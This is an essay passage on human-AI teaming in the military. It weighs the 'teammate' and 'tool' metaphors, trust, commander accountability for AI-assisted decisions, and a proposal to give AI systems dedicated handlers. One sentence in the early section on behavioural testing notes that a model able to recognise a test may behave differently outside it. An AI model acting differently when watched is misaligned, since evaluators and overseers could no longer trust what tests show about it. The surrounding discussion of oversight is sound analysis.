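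Army doctrine defines mutual trust as a shared confidence that commanders, subordinates and partners are competent and reliable. Diedrich and colleagues apply this to a reconnaissance team that parachutes in to watch a bridge. An AI suggests moving 500 metres north to hide the team's radio signal, then marks several hiding places on a map. The soldiers have to rely on this advice, which depends on predictions of what they will do. "Mutual" may sound like an odd word for this, but the soldiers need to know what the advice assumes about them. For example, if a hiding place is safe only when the team arrives before dawn, the screen should show that condition.

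They also propose judging AI by its observable behaviour, as the Army already judges recruits. The Army's rating guides give examples for each value, such as whether a soldier "is honest even in the face of consequences". This gives testers specific behaviour to look for, although a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it.

Balis and O'Neill say that insisting on human control is no longer enough, and that commanders must understand their "artificial teammates" well enough to collaborate with them and challenge them. They think trust currently runs only from the human to the machine. Teammates do not have to be equals, however. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) points out that members of human teams also differ in authority and responsibility, and that people should stay in charge of any team that includes an AI.

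The case for teamwork methods is therefore good, especially for systems that act without a prompt. The case for the word "teammate" is weaker, because engineers could meet all three requirements in a product that everyone calls a tool.

### Objections to the teammate metaphor

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wants designers to build "supertools" instead of AI teammates. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), he thinks the teammate metaphor is inaccurate and harms design by leading designers to imitate human conversation and blur responsibility. Treating AI as a tool, he argues, leads to predictable results and clear human control. For example, a planner might get more from a map showing 300 possible routes at once than from a chatbot that recommends one.

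Most researchers in the field don't share his view, according to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024). Critics say that defenders of the tool metaphor pick examples that are too simple. They say these examples leave out the work the teammate metaphor was meant for, which is complex, mentally demanding and involves several tasks at once.

Interviews with designers and developers in *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) support both sides. People who treated a language model as a teammate found it harder to justify decisions and to say who was responsible for an error. One researcher said that once the model feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". But the same approach helped with brainstorming and early design, as long as a person clearly made the final judgement. The military equivalent is software that suggests additional options for a plan after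 the staff have drafted their own options.

Another worry is that people will trust a system too much because it seems to understand. Perry cites a study in which people rated moral advice from GPT-4o slightly higher than the advice of a New York Times ethics columnist. Those ratings measure how convincing the advice was to readers, who could not see the results of following it. A humanlike appearance may matter less than critics fear, however, since people in Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiment gave in to a plain text box almost as often as to a talking humanoid.

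### Who answers for an AI-assisted decision

Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues (2023) write in *Trusting AI*, a study for the US Army War College, that a commander's trust in soldiers depends partly on being able to hold them accountable when they break the law. Nobody can hold software accountable in this way. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, which may prevent further errors, but a family bereaved by an earlier error is unlikely to regard that as justice.

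A commander can be legally responsible for crimes committed by people under his authority if he was in a position to know about them. The Nuremberg tribunals would not ordinarily let a commander claim ignorance of reports sent to his own headquarters. AI makes this rule harder to apply. If software sends a headquarters 5,000 messages a day and nobody opens the one that contains a warning, it seems harsh to treat the commander as having read it. But excusing him would reward headquarters for producing more than they can read. A fairer rule would hold him responsible for letting the volume exceed what his staff could handle.

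Pfaff and colleagues warn that if people can blame the machine, they have a reason to use it more and to blame it even when a person was at fault. The laws of war may then weaken as violations go unpunished. Pfaff and colleagues also warn that commanders may refuse to use a system that would have saved lives if they have to answer for every harm, including harms they neither intended nor caused.

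Even a thorough investigation may not settle whether the human or the machine was wrong. Pfaff and colleagues attribute the *Vincennes* disaster to automation bias. They say Aegis registered the airliner as an Iranian fighter and the crew believed it. Kahn and colleagues argue that the crew relied too little on the system, which fits the Navy's findings better. A headquarters should therefore record exactly what the screen showed, as well as who approved the strike.

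### The humans-as-handlers proposal

Wood suggests thinking of the officer as a handler and the AI as something like a military working dog. Nobody fully understands why a dog does what it does, and it may disobey. Armies use dogs anyway, because a handler who has worked with one for a long time can often tell when something is wrong. Wood thinks this familiarity matters more than transparency. For example, an owner may trust a pet more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about animal behaviour.

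Under the proposal, handlers join while developers are still training the system. They learn what data went into it, watch its mistakes and try to trick or break it. In operations, officers give orders to the handler, who decides whether using the system would be lawful and must refuse if it would put civilians at too much risk. The handler answers for what the system does. Afterwards, handlers help technicians find faults, and they have a say in retraining.

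Wood wants handlers to view the AI as a teammate, even though it isn't an agent, because he thinks it is risky to treat an unpredictable system as a simple tool like a hammer. He admits that the comparison with dogs has limits. One AI may run on many machines at once, so its mistakes can spread, and it is unclear how software could be sincere. Soldiers may also become too attached. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. To address this, Wood proposes pairing the handler with the program and treating the machine that carries it as replaceable.

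He calls the proposal a sketch, and no trial has yet shown that handlers catch more errors than ordinary users. His evidence about pets is also mixed. He concedes in a footnote that familiarity may not lead directly to accurate prediction and that handlers also need some technical knowledge.

### Where the dog analogy breaks down

The analogy fits a vehicle detector that a small team uses in one valley and nobody updates for a season, but it fits a large language model much less well.

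A dog changes slowly, but the Pentagon wants to deploy new frontier models within 30 days of their release. Suppose a handler reviews 50 of a model's outputs a day and later finds out whether one in ten was correct. After 30 days, she will have checked 150 outputs. If the model is wrong 2 per cent of the time, about three of those will be mistakes, too few to reveal a pattern. Her intuitions about the old model may then mislead her about its replacement.

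A dog also has one handler or a few, while Maven has more than 100,000 users. None of them can attend a commercial model's training or decide how its developer retrains it. An update can change the system for everybody overnight, and a mistake that one handler discovers may be happening in hundreds of other headquarters. Under the rule for commanders, it would be unfair to hold a handler responsible for faults she couldn't have known about or prevented.

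A language model's fluency causes a different problem, because a busy officer may accept its persuasive explanation of why a suitcase is dangerous instead of looking inside. A detection dog that sits down beside the suitcase gives no reasons, so its handler has to open the suitcase or call someone who can. The handler can also watch the dog's posture for signs of confusion, but a model's prose may be equally smooth whether its answer is right or wrong.

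An army could keep the useful part of the proposal by giving each headquarters a handler for its own installation of the software, which has its own data, permissions and model version. The handler would run the same private test cases after every update, record failures, teach the other users and be able to reject a new version. The job resembles that of the responsible AI officer CSET proposes, but with more authority. It would also require many trained people, 2,000 if there were one handler for every 50 Maven users. Pfaff and colleagues found three officers when they searched the Army's personnel system for people with three new AI skill codes.

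### What the word changes in practice

| Name | Likely interface | Likely training | Question after an error | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | Conversation, and suggestions that nobody asked for | Exercises in which staff practise working with the system and challenging it | What did the person and the AI each contribute? | People defer to it or blame it |
| Tool | Commands, settings and displays of the data | Instruction in its functions and limits | Who used it, and did it work as specified? | People overlook what it does without a prompt |
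| Handled system | Version, history of failures and an easy way to stop it | Long practice with one system, including attempts to break it | Should the handler have used it here? | The handler takes the blame for faults made elsewhere |

An army can mix these approaches. A targeting aid could have the plain interface of a tool, the exercises of a partner and a handler who can switch it off. After an error, investigators should also ask questions beyond those in the row that matches the system's name. At Minab, asking only who used the software would have missed the agency that kept the database.

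*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the usual prediction that calling an AI a partner will let people escape blame. In four studies, 1,801 participants considered a bank loan that had gone wrong, where it was unclear who was at fault. They assigned the human employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. This happened even when participants imagined that they were the employee. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI as having less freedom to choose.

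These results suggest that the officer at the screen may get too much of the blame, while the supplier and the people who chose the system get too little. They don't show what would happen after an air strike. The researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance, and they compared an AI teammate with a human one, so they didn't test whether calling an AI a "teammate" rather than a "tool" changes people's judgements. An armed force could guard against misplaced blame by writing down, before it fields a system, who is responsible for the data, the model, the operating limits and each approval.

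### Which disagreements are verbal?

Baier and the engineers who write about "trust in AI" can agree on every fact about a ranking aid, including that it has no goodwill, that it is right 97 per cent of the time in daylight and that analysts must keep checking it. They then disagree only about whether to call relying on it "trust". Similarly, once everyone agrees on what a system without intentions may do and who is in charge, whether to call it a "teammate" is only a question of wording.

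One real disagreement is whether software should change a plan without being asked, because the answer determines what engineers build. Another is whether a handler can know a shared, frequently updated model well enough to notice when it is failing.

A headquarters could measure the effect of the word itself by introducing the same system to one group of officers as a teammate and to another as a tool, then planting errors in its advice. If one group accepted 40 per cent of the wrong advice and the other 30 per cent, the test would need about 360 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If each officer saw five, that would take 72 officers per group, and more if officers differ a lot in how readily they accept advice.

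No experiment can settle how much a handler should answer for a fault she could not have found. Wood would hold her responsible for whatever the system does. Pfaff and colleagues' warning about excessive accountability suggests a narrower duty, covering what she knew, what she should have checked and whether she should have used the system at all. This is fairer to her, but she would not be to blame for some deaths, so the armed force and its suppliers would have to answer for their choices in providing her with the system.
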